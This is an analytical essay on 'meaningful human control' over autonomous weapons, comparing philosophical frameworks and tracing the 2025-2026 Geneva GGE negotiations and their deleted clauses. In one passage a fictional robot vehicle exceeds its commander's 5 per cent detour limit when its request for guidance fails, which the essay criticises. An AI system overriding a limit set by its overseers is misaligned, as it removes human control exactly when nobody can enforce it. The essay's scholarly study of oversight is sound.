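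One of Devitt's less controversial examples is a smart torpedo sent to disable a ship. Long before the launch, the commander would simulate possible situations with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow them. They might ask what the torpedo should do if a fishing boat crossed its path, or if another vessel sounded like the target. They would use the answers to write down which actions the torpedo may take, under what conditions, and which it must never take.

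The resulting document would describe the torpedo and the conditions in which it works, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations that apply, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would assign responsibility by separating functions that the manufacturer designed from behaviour that the commander authorised. Once launched, the torpedo would compare its sensor readings with the planned situations, carry out the matching action and keep a record for the commander to examine later. The planners would also need to set a default action for situations they had not foreseen, most obviously breaking off the attack.

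Devitt admits that the medical precedent is discouraging. There is a good deal of evidence that advance care directives often fail to achieve what matters to patients, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few people can foresee them in enough detail. War is even harder to plan for, because the enemy tries to create situations the planners did not expect. Devitt replies that machines can be limited to the functions for which planning works and that, unlike patients, they will not change their minds. Devitt also makes the directive's validity depend on what the commander knew. A commander who received only facts selected to suit someone else's agenda would not be morally responsible for the result.

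This version of command shares much with what Article 36 wants from commanders before activation. The main difference is that Devitt sets no legal limits on targets, area or duration, and leaves the contents of each directive to individual states. A state could write a strict directive for a torpedo or a loose one for a swarm.

Hepworth and colleagues depart further from control. They base their proposal on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why but lets them decide how. A machine would receive the same kind of order and act on its own initiative within the commander's intent. They argue that nobody needs to predict everything the machine will do, which may be impossible, and that designers should instead give it constraints and preferences that resemble the commander's.

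They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's request for guidance does not get through, so it takes the detour without an answer. The commander approves the decision partway through, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

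This behaviour is sensible in an ambulance but would be alarming in a weapon, because the limit stopped applying just when nobody could enforce it. If a commander had judged an attack lawful only west of a certain road, and a munition without a link crossed the road to fulfil the "intent", later approval would not make the original judgement cover what lay on the other side. Directive 3000.09 instead requires a weapon that cannot stay within its limits to stop or seek operator input. Mission command also relies on mutual trust between commanders and subordinates, in which Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot take part.

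### Is "meaningful" too vague for law?

Both papers object that "meaningful human control" has no settled definition. Devitt calls "meaningful" subjective and ambiguous, and notes that some people see no need to add it to "control". The lack of a definition would matter in practice if a treaty made it a crime to attack without meaningful control. Officers would need to know before an attack whether their control was enough, and courts in different countries might give different answers.

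However, IHL already relies on open standards. It has no formula for how much civilian harm is excessive for a given military advantage. It leaves that judgement to the commander, and lawyers test it by asking what a "reasonable military commander" would have decided, a standard that Devitt links to the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. If courts can apply "excessive" and "reasonable", they could probably learn to apply "meaningful".

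A judge deciding whether an action was "reasonable" imagines a competent officer with the same information, and armies can draw on years of training and legal advice to do the same. The comparison between "reasonable" and "meaningful" is limited because "meaningful" has no such reference point. Negotiators could supply one, for example by asking whether a reasonable commander would have thought they understood the weapon and its surroundings well enough to launch it.

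Moyes's reply that "appropriate" would be just as vague also applies to the American wording. In 2018, the United States told the GGE that "appropriate" was a flexible term because no single level of human judgement suits every situation. Allies mix the terms; according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" in one defence publication, while its wider doctrine uses "meaningful human control", achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". Forty-two states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the GGE in September 2025.

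### What "appropriate" rules out

Horowitz told reporters that Directive 3000.09 "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). An autonomous drone that targets people, which the ICRC would ban, could therefore go into service if senior officials approved it.

The directive excludes some weapons, mostly through its specific duties. A munition would fail if testers found that it behaved unpredictably in realistic conditions, or if trained operators could not understand its controls. The word "appropriate" adds little. The directive sets no maximum area or duration, because weapons are judged against what the commander intended. If a commander meant a munition to search a whole province for a month, and tests showed that it could do so reliably, officials could find the level of judgement appropriate. The remaining obstacle would be IHL, and lawyers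 disagree about how far it limits such an attack.

Officials inside the department who want the weapon's military benefits also decide whether its human involvement is sufficient, and outsiders seldom learn their reasons. Outsiders cannot assume that programmes follow internal rules either. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, which found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely. Those guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09, so the finding does not show that anyone broke the directive, but it does weaken the case for relying on a state's own procedures.

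Some software may escape the senior review. Bondar and Mande argue that officials still apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to the drone or munition that delivers the force. Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones could soon decide to strike without an operator. If each drone only attacks the target it receives, officials might class the drone as semi-autonomous and exempt it from review, even though no person picked the target. CSIS therefore wants the revised directive to cover any software that can select and engage targets through the weapons it controls.

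## The case for treating control as a property of the whole designed system

If software in a command post can pick the target for a drone fifty kilometres away, an inspector who examines only the drone, or only the soldier who launched it, will learn little about how much control people have over the attack. Some philosophers and engineers therefore assess control across the whole system, including the sensors and software, the people who build, launch and supervise the weapon, and the training and orders that connect them. On this view, physically operating a weapon is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control over it.

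Armed forces already divide up the decisions behind an attack. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), a chapter for the Dutch research organisation TNO, cites an analysis that counts 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war and ending with the strike. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* sorts the people involved into three groups. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen, commanders decide where and against what to use the weapon, and operators guide it, watch it and stop it. Operators may have the least control of the three, although public debate treats them as the main safeguard.

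People made every decision when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The planners meant to hit a Yugoslav military procurement office but identified the wrong building. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* points out that the attack should have involved little uncertainty, since the intended target was known and could not move. The crew had full control of the bombs but could not control a mistake that someone else had made earlier.

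### Tracking and tracing

The most influential account of this kind is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Under that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to good reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may fail the first test, because they can see that a neighbour in the street needs help but cannot make themselves go out. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, so the two tests become conditions for control.

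The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what a person would have believed if the facts had been different. Let P be the statement that there are children at the target. A system tracks P if both of these hold:

- If P were true, the system would indicate that children are present.
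- If P were false, the system would not indicate that children are present.

One correct answer does not prove tracking, because the system may have been right for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

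The system must also act on what it detects. If a commander would call off an attack after learning about the children, the weapon has to stop or give the commander a chance to stop it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends on whether the machine's behaviour would change along with its controllers' reasons and goals. Engineers usually think of control instead as a causal link between an operator and a machine.

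The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. This person does not have to be present at the strike. Similarly, a drunk driver may be in no state to make decisions at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because they chose to drink before driving.

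A weapon can meet both conditions in an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander is plainly to blame. Control in this sense ensures that somebody is answerable for an attack, but whether the attack is lawful still depends on IHL.

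Later philosophers have found gaps in both conditions. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, observes that reasons do not always favour a single course of action. Two competent commanders might disagree about whether destroying one tank is worth the risk to a nearby farmhouse, and then a weapon has no single right answer to track. Kozlovski also notes that the tracing condition does not settle whether a person must understand the system's inner workings as an expert would or only know how it usually behaves. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) examines how a system can follow its immediate instructions perfectly and still defeat the purpose behind them. For example, a munition might destroy its target vehicle but leave the wreck blocking the road that the commander wanted to open.

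### How a weapon with a constant operator can fail

Suppose an army buys a loitering munition that searches for enemy armoured vehicles. An operator watches its video throughout the flight, and the munition cannot strike until the operator presses a button. The software was trained on photographs of armoured vehicles taken during a wet spring and photographs of tractors taken during a dry summer, so it learned to detect mud instead of armoured vehicles.

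After a night of rain, the munition finds a tractor in a muddy field. The operator sees a blurred shape with the label "armoured vehicle", has eight seconds to decide, and presses the button. The munition fails the tracking condition because its labels depend on the state of the ground and not on the kind of vehicle. The operator would never choose to kill a farmer, but that reason has no effect on what happens, because nothing on the screen suggests that there is a farmer to spare. (Automation bias would make the operator even less likely to question the label.)

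The munition can also fail the tracing condition, which requires someone who both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Its engineers know the software is unreliable on unfamiliar ground, but they assume the operator will catch its mistakes. The operator accepts responsibility for every strike, but assumes the engineers have tested the software in all weather conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, and commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon.

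Good procedures may not be enough to prevent this. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep control of an autonomous weapon even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that commanders could do everything the procedures would require. Besides knowing the weapon and its surroundings, as Article 36 would also require, a general would have to consider before each launch whether the enemy could tamper with the software, how well the operators were trained, and whether the staff could switch the weapon off in time. Generals would need training to understand all this, and ordering them to understand it does not provide that training.

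### Four questions for an engineer

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to build from directly. To make them more practical, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, including van den Hoven, propose four properties that a system should have in *Meaningful human control* (2021). They developed the properties through structured brainstorming among engineers, designers and philosophers, and illustrated them with self-driving cars and hiring software. The properties come from reasoning rather than experiments, but each suggests a question that an engineer could ask about the munition.

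A munition's design should define where it may search and strike, and include something that stops it from doing so anywhere else. Car makers define an "operational design domain", the roads and weather in which a self-driving system can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral part, which covers what the system ought to do. For example, a munition may be able to recognise a tank in a village street, but the army may decide that it should not attack there. Engineers can enforce the edge of the village with a geofence, a boundary programmed into the navigation software. They have no comparable device for a rule against excessive harm, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the moral boundaries will remain blurred. People therefore need to know where the software's limits stop being reliable.

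The operator's understanding of the task, the surroundings and the limits of both person and machine needs to be compatible with how the software represents them. The software's target category of armoured vehicles might include armoured ambulances, which the law protects, while the operator takes the label to mean fighting vehicles. The operator's understanding of who is in charge also needs to match the software's design. A driver may believe that an automated car has control while the car's software treats the driver as having it, and a munition could be designed with the same flaw.

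*Could the person who would take the blame for a bad strike have prevented it?* Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier research on human-machine systems, which comes to this:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. An operator with an abort button has the authority to stop the munition. But if the video arrives two seconds late and the final dive lasts a second and a half, the operator cannot stop it during the dive and should not be held responsible for failing to. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that someone in this position becomes a scapegoat for faults in the design.

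If the munition hits the wrong vehicle, investigators can find the human decisions that led to it only with records of who chose the photographs, who set the confidence level at which the software labels a target, and who drew the search area. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want these people to know, when they make their decisions, that those decisions have moral consequences. Someone sorting photographs in an office may not realise that a farmer's life could depend on the selection.

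According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system that completely lacks any one of these four properties is not under meaningful human control, but a system that has all four may still fall short. How much of each is enough depends on the case, so engineers face the same uncertainty as a commander reading Article 36's list of elements. Measurement might reduce that uncertainty. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' own reports with records of their behaviour to judge whether they have meaningful control of partly automated cars. An army could collect similar data from operators in training.

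### Matching the control to the mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), start from the reasons for wanting human control and derive three roles that people would have to fill to satisfy them. As a *fail-safe*, a person prevents a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians. As a *bearer of accountability*, a person is involved enough in the decision that a court can attribute an unlawful attack to them. As a *moral agent*, a person rather than a machine makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

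People can fill these roles only if they know the weapon's limits and can follow what it is doing. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require training against automation bias, screens that show the machine's data in a form people can understand, and software that explains why it proposes a target. They concede that such explanations are hard to get from neural networks, which the munition would use to recognise vehicles.

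The amount of control would vary with the weapon and its use. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks the target, and a person supervises and can abort.
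5. A program selects and attacks targets within a mission set at activation, and no person is involved after that.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could permit less control only through internationally agreed exceptions, written as "if-then" rules about the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. If a system only defends against incoming rockets and shells, as Iron Dome does, level 4 may be acceptable. If people have already chosen the target during planning, level 3 may be enough, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Level 3 is also the minimum for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians. Loitering, machine learning and swarming make a weapon harder to predict, so they count in favour of levels 1 and 2.

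This model is consistent with the American view that no single level of control suits every weapon, but it does not let each state set its own level. If states failed to agree on an exception, the strict default would still apply. Military powers that want more freedom would have a reason to negotiate exceptions, but also a reason to stay out of the treaty.

### Designing a team of people and machines

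Van Diggelen and colleagues propose that in a team of soldiers and machines, people should make all the moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as safety or privacy, but a machine may carry out a decision a person has already made. They admit that the boundary is unclear. A guided torpedo carries out a decision its crew made at launch. A naval mine that waits for a ship's acoustic signature has a less precise instruction, and an uncrewed vessel's order to "neutralise" whatever it classifies as a threat leaves a good deal open to interpretation.

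People can make moral decisions before a mission ("prior control") or during it ("realtime control"). Deciding beforehand gives them more time to think but less information about what the machine will meet. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend making as many of these decisions as possible in advance and keeping a way to adjust them at the last minute.

They offer a set of "team design patterns" for this. Suppose a surveillance drone could inspect an area more thoroughly by flying low, but doing so would intrude on residents' privacy. In one pattern, a person decides before the flight that the drone must stay high over civilians. In another, the drone flies by itself until a person watching the video notices civilians and takes over. In a third, software on the drone detects morally sensitive situations and hands the decision to a person. The person would then not have to watch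 constantly, but only if the software reliably detected these situations.

To learn what soldiers thought of working in such a team, the researchers put eight of them through a virtual-reality mission. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion in a block of flats. Each simulated team had three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Some participants said that control mattered but should not add to their workload by making them approve many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. In response, the researchers added design requirements to limit communication and keep soldiers aware of each robot's location and activities.

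An early trial with eight participants and unarmed robots cannot show which pattern works best, and the researchers had not yet chosen a pattern to test. They recorded how much control the soldiers felt they had, which may differ from how much they actually had. The trial still suggests that the obvious remedy, asking a person to approve more actions, has a drawback that designers would not discover from the philosophy alone.

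### One munition under three frameworks

Suppose engineers retrain the army's munition software with photographs from every season, and commanders learn when it still makes mistakes. The army now wants to send the munition against a column of tanks in a desert valley that all civilians have left. Enemy jamming will cut the data link, so nobody will be able to intervene after launch. The munition will search for fifteen minutes, stay inside a geofence and destroy itself if it finds nothing.

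The weapon could pass the tracking test because in that valley it responds to the differences that matter to the commander, and the tracing test because the commander understands it and accepts the blame if it goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that an unsupervised weapon could be under control in an unstructured environment with today's technology, but they leave open whether future weapons could be, for the right kind of operation. An empty valley and a short flight are about as favourable conditions as an army is likely to find.

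The four properties are harder to satisfy. The valley is a clear domain and the army can log every decision, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want people to be able to influence a system throughout its operation and bring it back if it strays. Nobody can do this once the link is lost. On a strict reading, the munition therefore lacks the third property and is not under meaningful human control. The engineers might argue that the geofence and the self-destruct timer serve the same purpose, and that the commander should answer only for what could be decided before launch.

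Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject this use however well the munition performed, because it operates at level 5, which none of their proposed exceptions allows. If the army restored the link and let an operator abort the attack, the munition might have all four properties described by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. But it would only move to level 4, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow for defensive systems. They would require level 3 or stricter human control for an attack on crewed tanks, and would probably want a person to choose each tank because the munition loiters and uses machine learning.

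The verdicts differ because the frameworks have different purposes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the attack to reflect somebody's reasons and that person to be able to answer for it, which careful work before launch may achieve. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want a person to act as a fail-safe if circumstances change, which is impossible once the munition is out of contact. How much a fail-safe would add depends partly on how well testing can predict the munition's behaviour in the valley.

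The original munition, with its constant operator, would reach level 3. That might satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale in the empty valley, but the munition would still fail their requirement that operators understand what the machine is doing. A treaty that adopted the scale without the rules on training and design would permit it.

### Can shared control leave nobody in control?

If developers, commanders and operators all control a weapon, each can blame the others when it kills the wrong people. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) argues that when algorithm designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders share responsibility, none of them may fully own the action, and states can use this to evade blame. *What is meaningful human control anyway*, an article from the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute, imagines an autonomous weapon killing six non-combatants.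 It criticises the public for asking only about the operator's control, and points to the developers and the planner who authorised strikes in the area. Considering their roles makes the inquiry fairer, but it also gives the operator more people to blame.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) formally defines diffusion of responsibility. Roughly, people are responsible for an outcome if they could have prevented it, and a procedure permits diffusion if more than one person can be responsible for the same outcome. If an analyst and a commander must both approve a strike, either could have prevented it, so each can blame the other. The army could avoid this by letting the commander decide alone, but it would lose a second chance to notice a mistake. For weapons, some shared responsibility is probably worth keeping, provided that nobody can use it to avoid accountability.

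The tracing condition helps here because people who each have only partial understanding cannot satisfy it together, however many take part. However, the one person who does satisfy it could be a junior engineer with no power to stop a launch, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule about ability and authority is also needed.

A further reply is that people can share responsibility without reducing it. The philosopher Miller (2025) describes a soldier who reports a man apparently burying a bomb, analysts who confirm the report from drone video, a commander who gives the order, and an operator who fires. Each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. The armed forces can also make one of them, such as the commander, officially answerable for the whole action. Miller thinks institutions can close gaps in responsibility by redesigning people's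 roles in this way. Whether a court could convict anyone in his example is a separate question. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) adds practical requirements, including logs of what the system did and a clear division of roles and skills.

Miller's account works best for people who act together towards a shared end. The drone crew all want to kill the man only if he is burying a bomb. A contractor who sorted photographs for the munition's software three years earlier had no such end, and may not have known what the photographs were for. Miller would hold designers and manufacturers partly responsible if they knew that a weapon was unpredictable, but the contractor did not know this.

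Someone closer to the launch would therefore have to take responsibility for checking the contractor's work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this with aviation. Pilots rely on many engineers, inspectors and mechanics, but they must still check, or have others check, that an aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. The aircraft's designers must make such checks possible. An army cannot check a munition in this way if the supplier will not disclose how its software was trained. The army's commander may be willing to take the blame for the munition's errors, but does not understand it well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

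## What states agreed and what they deleted in Geneva

Governments in Geneva had to find wording that supporters of all three approaches could accept. A government can easily praise human control in a speech, so the clauses that delegations fought to remove are better evidence of where they disagree. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, proposed draft rules in 2024 and kept revising them, so delegates called the draft the rolling text. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists one draft from 18 December 2025 and three from 2026, dated 5 June, 7 July and 3 September. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

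### The draft of December 2025

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), named after the diplomats' initials for lethal autonomous weapon systems, is the December version. It borrowed from each approach. Its rules rested on IHL, as the military powers wanted, but it also listed limits on each operation and measures for testing, training and reducing bias in data. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed, under its central provision, to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. States were supposed to ensure this through several measures:

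- People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Those responsible for its use can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
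- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- It operates only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

A commander sending loitering munitions against tanks might therefore limit them to one valley, one hour and six strikes. The draft contained no figures, and said only that states "should" take these measures.

The prohibitions were firmer. The draft barred the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack could not be anticipated and limited "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". It also barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. It did not include the ban on targeting people that the ICRC and campaigners wanted.

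### What changed by September

By June the chair had added a clause requiring these weapons to be sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The July draft no longer contained the restriction to military objects. In August the ICRC asked states to restore it in a stricter form, limited to military objectives by nature, but otherwise urged them to keep the July draft as a minimum.

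Delegations instead made much larger cuts in the last week. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly 한겨레21, compares the June draft with the published report. The last column below lists the deletions it found.

| Provision | December 2025 | June and July 2026 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
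| Responsible chain of command | In | In | Not among the reported deletions |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | In | In | Out |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | In | In | Not among the reported deletions |
| Limit on the number of engagements | In | In | Out |
| No major change to mission parameters without a person | In | In | Out |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | In | In | Not among the reported deletions |
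| Use only against military objects | In | Out by July | Apparently still out |
| Ban on making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | In | In | Out |
| New review after a significant modification | In | In | Out |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent | Added | Out |

The four properties in the last row had been in the draft for only a few months, so deleting them returned that part of the text to its December wording. Most of the other deletions were bigger changes, because they removed clauses that had remained through earlier rounds.

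Some cuts came very late. Turkey was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters on the afternoon of 4 September, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. If the Korean comparison is right, that clause was removed within hours of the report's adoption. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays an anonymously sourced report that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text during the final 15 hours and struck the words "predictable and reliable". Austria gave a similar account on the record without naming anyone, telling the preparatory meeting for the review conference that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute (United Nations).

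The chair removed the ban on making and transferring unlawful weapons. On 3 September he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He suggested that the clause could return in future negotiations (United Nations). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that such weapons could be diverted after a transfer. This deletion is weaker evidence of a disagreement about control than the others, since the argument was largely about how binding the text should sound.

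### What the report still contains

The report contains a shared description of the weapons, a statement that IHL applies to them, a requirement of "control and human judgement", and measures on risk and accountability. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the risk measures are based on a requirement that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects.

The description depends on what a weapon is capable of doing. States considered and rejected wording based on the purpose for which someone designed it, the chair explained just before the adoption. An army therefore cannot take a weapon outside the description by calling it a surveillance drone with an extra function. (Which components count as part of the weapon is a harder question.)

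However, the chair also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group that people have chosen. A munition sent to find any tank in a valley is covered, because it selects which tanks to attack. If officers have identified a particular formation and send the munition against it, the weapon appears to fall outside the description for that use. The reach of this exception would depend on how closely the officers had to identify the formation. An officer who knew only that "the enemy's northern column" was somewhere in the valley might claim the exception while leaving nearly all the searching to the munition.

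### Must anyone be able to foresee the effects?

Israel and the United States both opposed the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Israel wanted to keep only the part about limiting effects. According to 한겨레21, it argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make foreseeing the weapon's own effects a condition of lawful use, because unexpected things often happen in battle. The United States called the clause redundant because another clause already required states to use these weapons in accordance with international law.

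These objections cannot both be right, because the United States thought the clause merely repeated the law and Israel feared it went beyond it. The clause was limited to what IHL requires, which should have answered much of Israel's concern. Austria said that the clause had long been in the text without any delegation objecting, that it fully reflected existing law, and that the new concerns were hard to understand.

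Deleting the clause removed a test that lawyers could have applied to a particular weapon, though if the American view is correct, it did not change anyone's legal duties. The disagreement over Israel's objection is larger, because the ICRC reads existing law as requiring users to be able to "anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons". Under Israel's reading, an army could launch a munition after a careful assessment even if nobody could predict its software's behavior with much confidence. Under the ICRC's reading, that uncertainty could itself make the launch unlawful.

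The argument over the four properties was partly about vocabulary. Russia, India and Israel said it was unclear what terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" meant. A delegate from the University of Nottingham replied that engineers in AI and robotics already use them, and offered definitions:

- **Predictability:** people can reliably anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use.
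- **Traceability:** people record and preserve its inputs, outputs and behaviour, and can reconstruct them.
- **Explainability:** people can understand its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use.

Britain agreed that the terms were widely used in technical contexts, although none had a distinct legal meaning. It thought "traceable" overlapped with "explainable" and proposed keeping only "explainable", according to the UN transcript of the debate on 2 September. Italy wanted to keep both, arguing that people who understand how a system reaches its results are better able to find biases, assess their impact and prevent unintended engagements.

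Turkey objected that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, which it accepted was unattainable, but that it was still important for a weapon to be predictable. France, Australia and Singapore had already suggested asking for "adequate" or "sufficient" predictability as a compromise. Engineers may not be able to achieve even that for a learning system, but because this softer wording was available, the impossibility of perfect prediction does not explain why states deleted the requirement altogether.

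Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security jointly argued, as a fallback, that states could drop the four labels and keep most of the substance, because other clauses covered the same ground. For predictability, they pointed mainly to the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate, but that ban was then deleted too. They thought the text covered traceability least, so they proposed that states keep operational logs good enough to review how a weapon had functioned. Moon Ah-young of the Korean peace group Peacemomo, who watched the session, told 한겨레21 that the deletions weaken the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident.

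### Whose control?

Delegates also disagreed over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". In the first phrase, "human" applies to both nouns, but in the second it may apply only to "judgement", so a government could argue that a machine may exercise control.

Pakistan raised this danger on 1 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. It pointed out that people set the area, duration and target profile, and can still switch the weapon off. It warned that if the text did not call this control human, readers might conclude that "a machine could control itself". Sri Lanka feared that control would become technical administration, making it harder to convict a commander after an algorithm failed. Human Rights Watch (2026) also asked states to attach "human" to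 both words. Belgium considered even the old order a concession, because it had started from "meaningful human control".

Israel supported the reversal because the old phrase, read as a single concept, might suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. This explains the change only in part, because the July draft already made clear, as Norway pointed out, that human judgement and control did not necessarily mean constant direct control. Britain had a broader reason. It argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs, and that keeping human judgement to apply the law is what matters.

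A geofence is an easy case for both sides because, although it is a technical control, a person decides where to draw it. Software that can call off an attack is a harder case. Finland told the meeting that every weapon has a point after which people can no longer abort, but that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could still do so. Finland meant this as an advantage, and it might well save lives. But it also makes Pakistan's reading plausible, since Finland was already describing a machine that controls itself.

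But few governments openly asked for control without people. The chair's proposal stated that "human beings exercise such control directly or indirectly", and Israel kept those words in its own amendment. Greece accepted the new order because it thought this sentence settled the matter. The more practical dispute was over when people must exercise control. In 2025, the chair had asked delegations whether people always had to control or oversee the selection and engagement of targets directly, or could sometimes do so beforehand (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

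Ireland proposed that people must make the legal judgement and "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the system is operating. Singapore objected that nobody could do this in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland thought the reference to the whole operation implied a degree of continuous direct control. Norway read the proposal more narrowly. On its reading, people must be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one, even if they judged the attack lawful before launch.

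Pakistan identified the underlying disagreement most clearly, by separating care from capacity, the ability to restrain the weapon if the situation changes. A commander shows care by studying the map, checking the intelligence and choosing a sensible time. Suppose a commander carefully plans an attack on tanks in an empty valley, but jamming cuts the link and refugees then enter. The attack would satisfy a rule about care but might not satisfy one about capacity, unless the geofence and the timer happened to be tight enough. Supporters of flexible national rules mostly want to regulate care, while supporters of a treaty want to regulate capacity as well.

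Turkey recorded its interpretation before the adoption. It said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control. It added that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

### Duties or a menu

Delegations disagreed just as much about whether the listed measures were compulsory. Israel wanted states to use them only "where appropriate", as practical tools. Canada and Australia also opposed making every measure compulsory in all circumstances. The ICRC replied that all of them were necessary for autonomous weapons, although the details would vary. It noted that the list set no maximum area or duration, so states already had considerable freedom. Pakistan did not want the list to be "a menu from which states may select according to convenience".

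The United States took a middle position. It considered three measures always necessary under the rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It called the chair's wording on limiting effects too weak, because people must limit the effects, not just be able to. Other measures, such as stopping or redirecting an attack, would apply only where feasible. The United States also opposed a general requirement of "timely" deactivation, since IHL sets no abstract time limit on a weapon's operation. It preferred a rule modelled on the mines protocol, under which armies would neutralise a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer served its military purpose. That rule could allow a munition to keep searching for tanks for more than a month.

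Two of the deleted measures would have restricted such a munition more directly. The limit on the number of engagements would have addressed the fear that one decision could cover forty strikes over a week. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already included the number, but argued that making a weapon stop for a new authorisation after a certain number of strikes was a very practical way to keep it in line with human judgement. The ICRC, Nigeria, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt also wanted the explicit reference. Denmark welcomed its removal, and China wanted to drop duration and area too, leaving only the types of target. Deleting this limit weakened the text less than deleting the ban on unforeseeable effects, because an army can still limit the number of strikes, although the text no longer explicitly mentions doing so.

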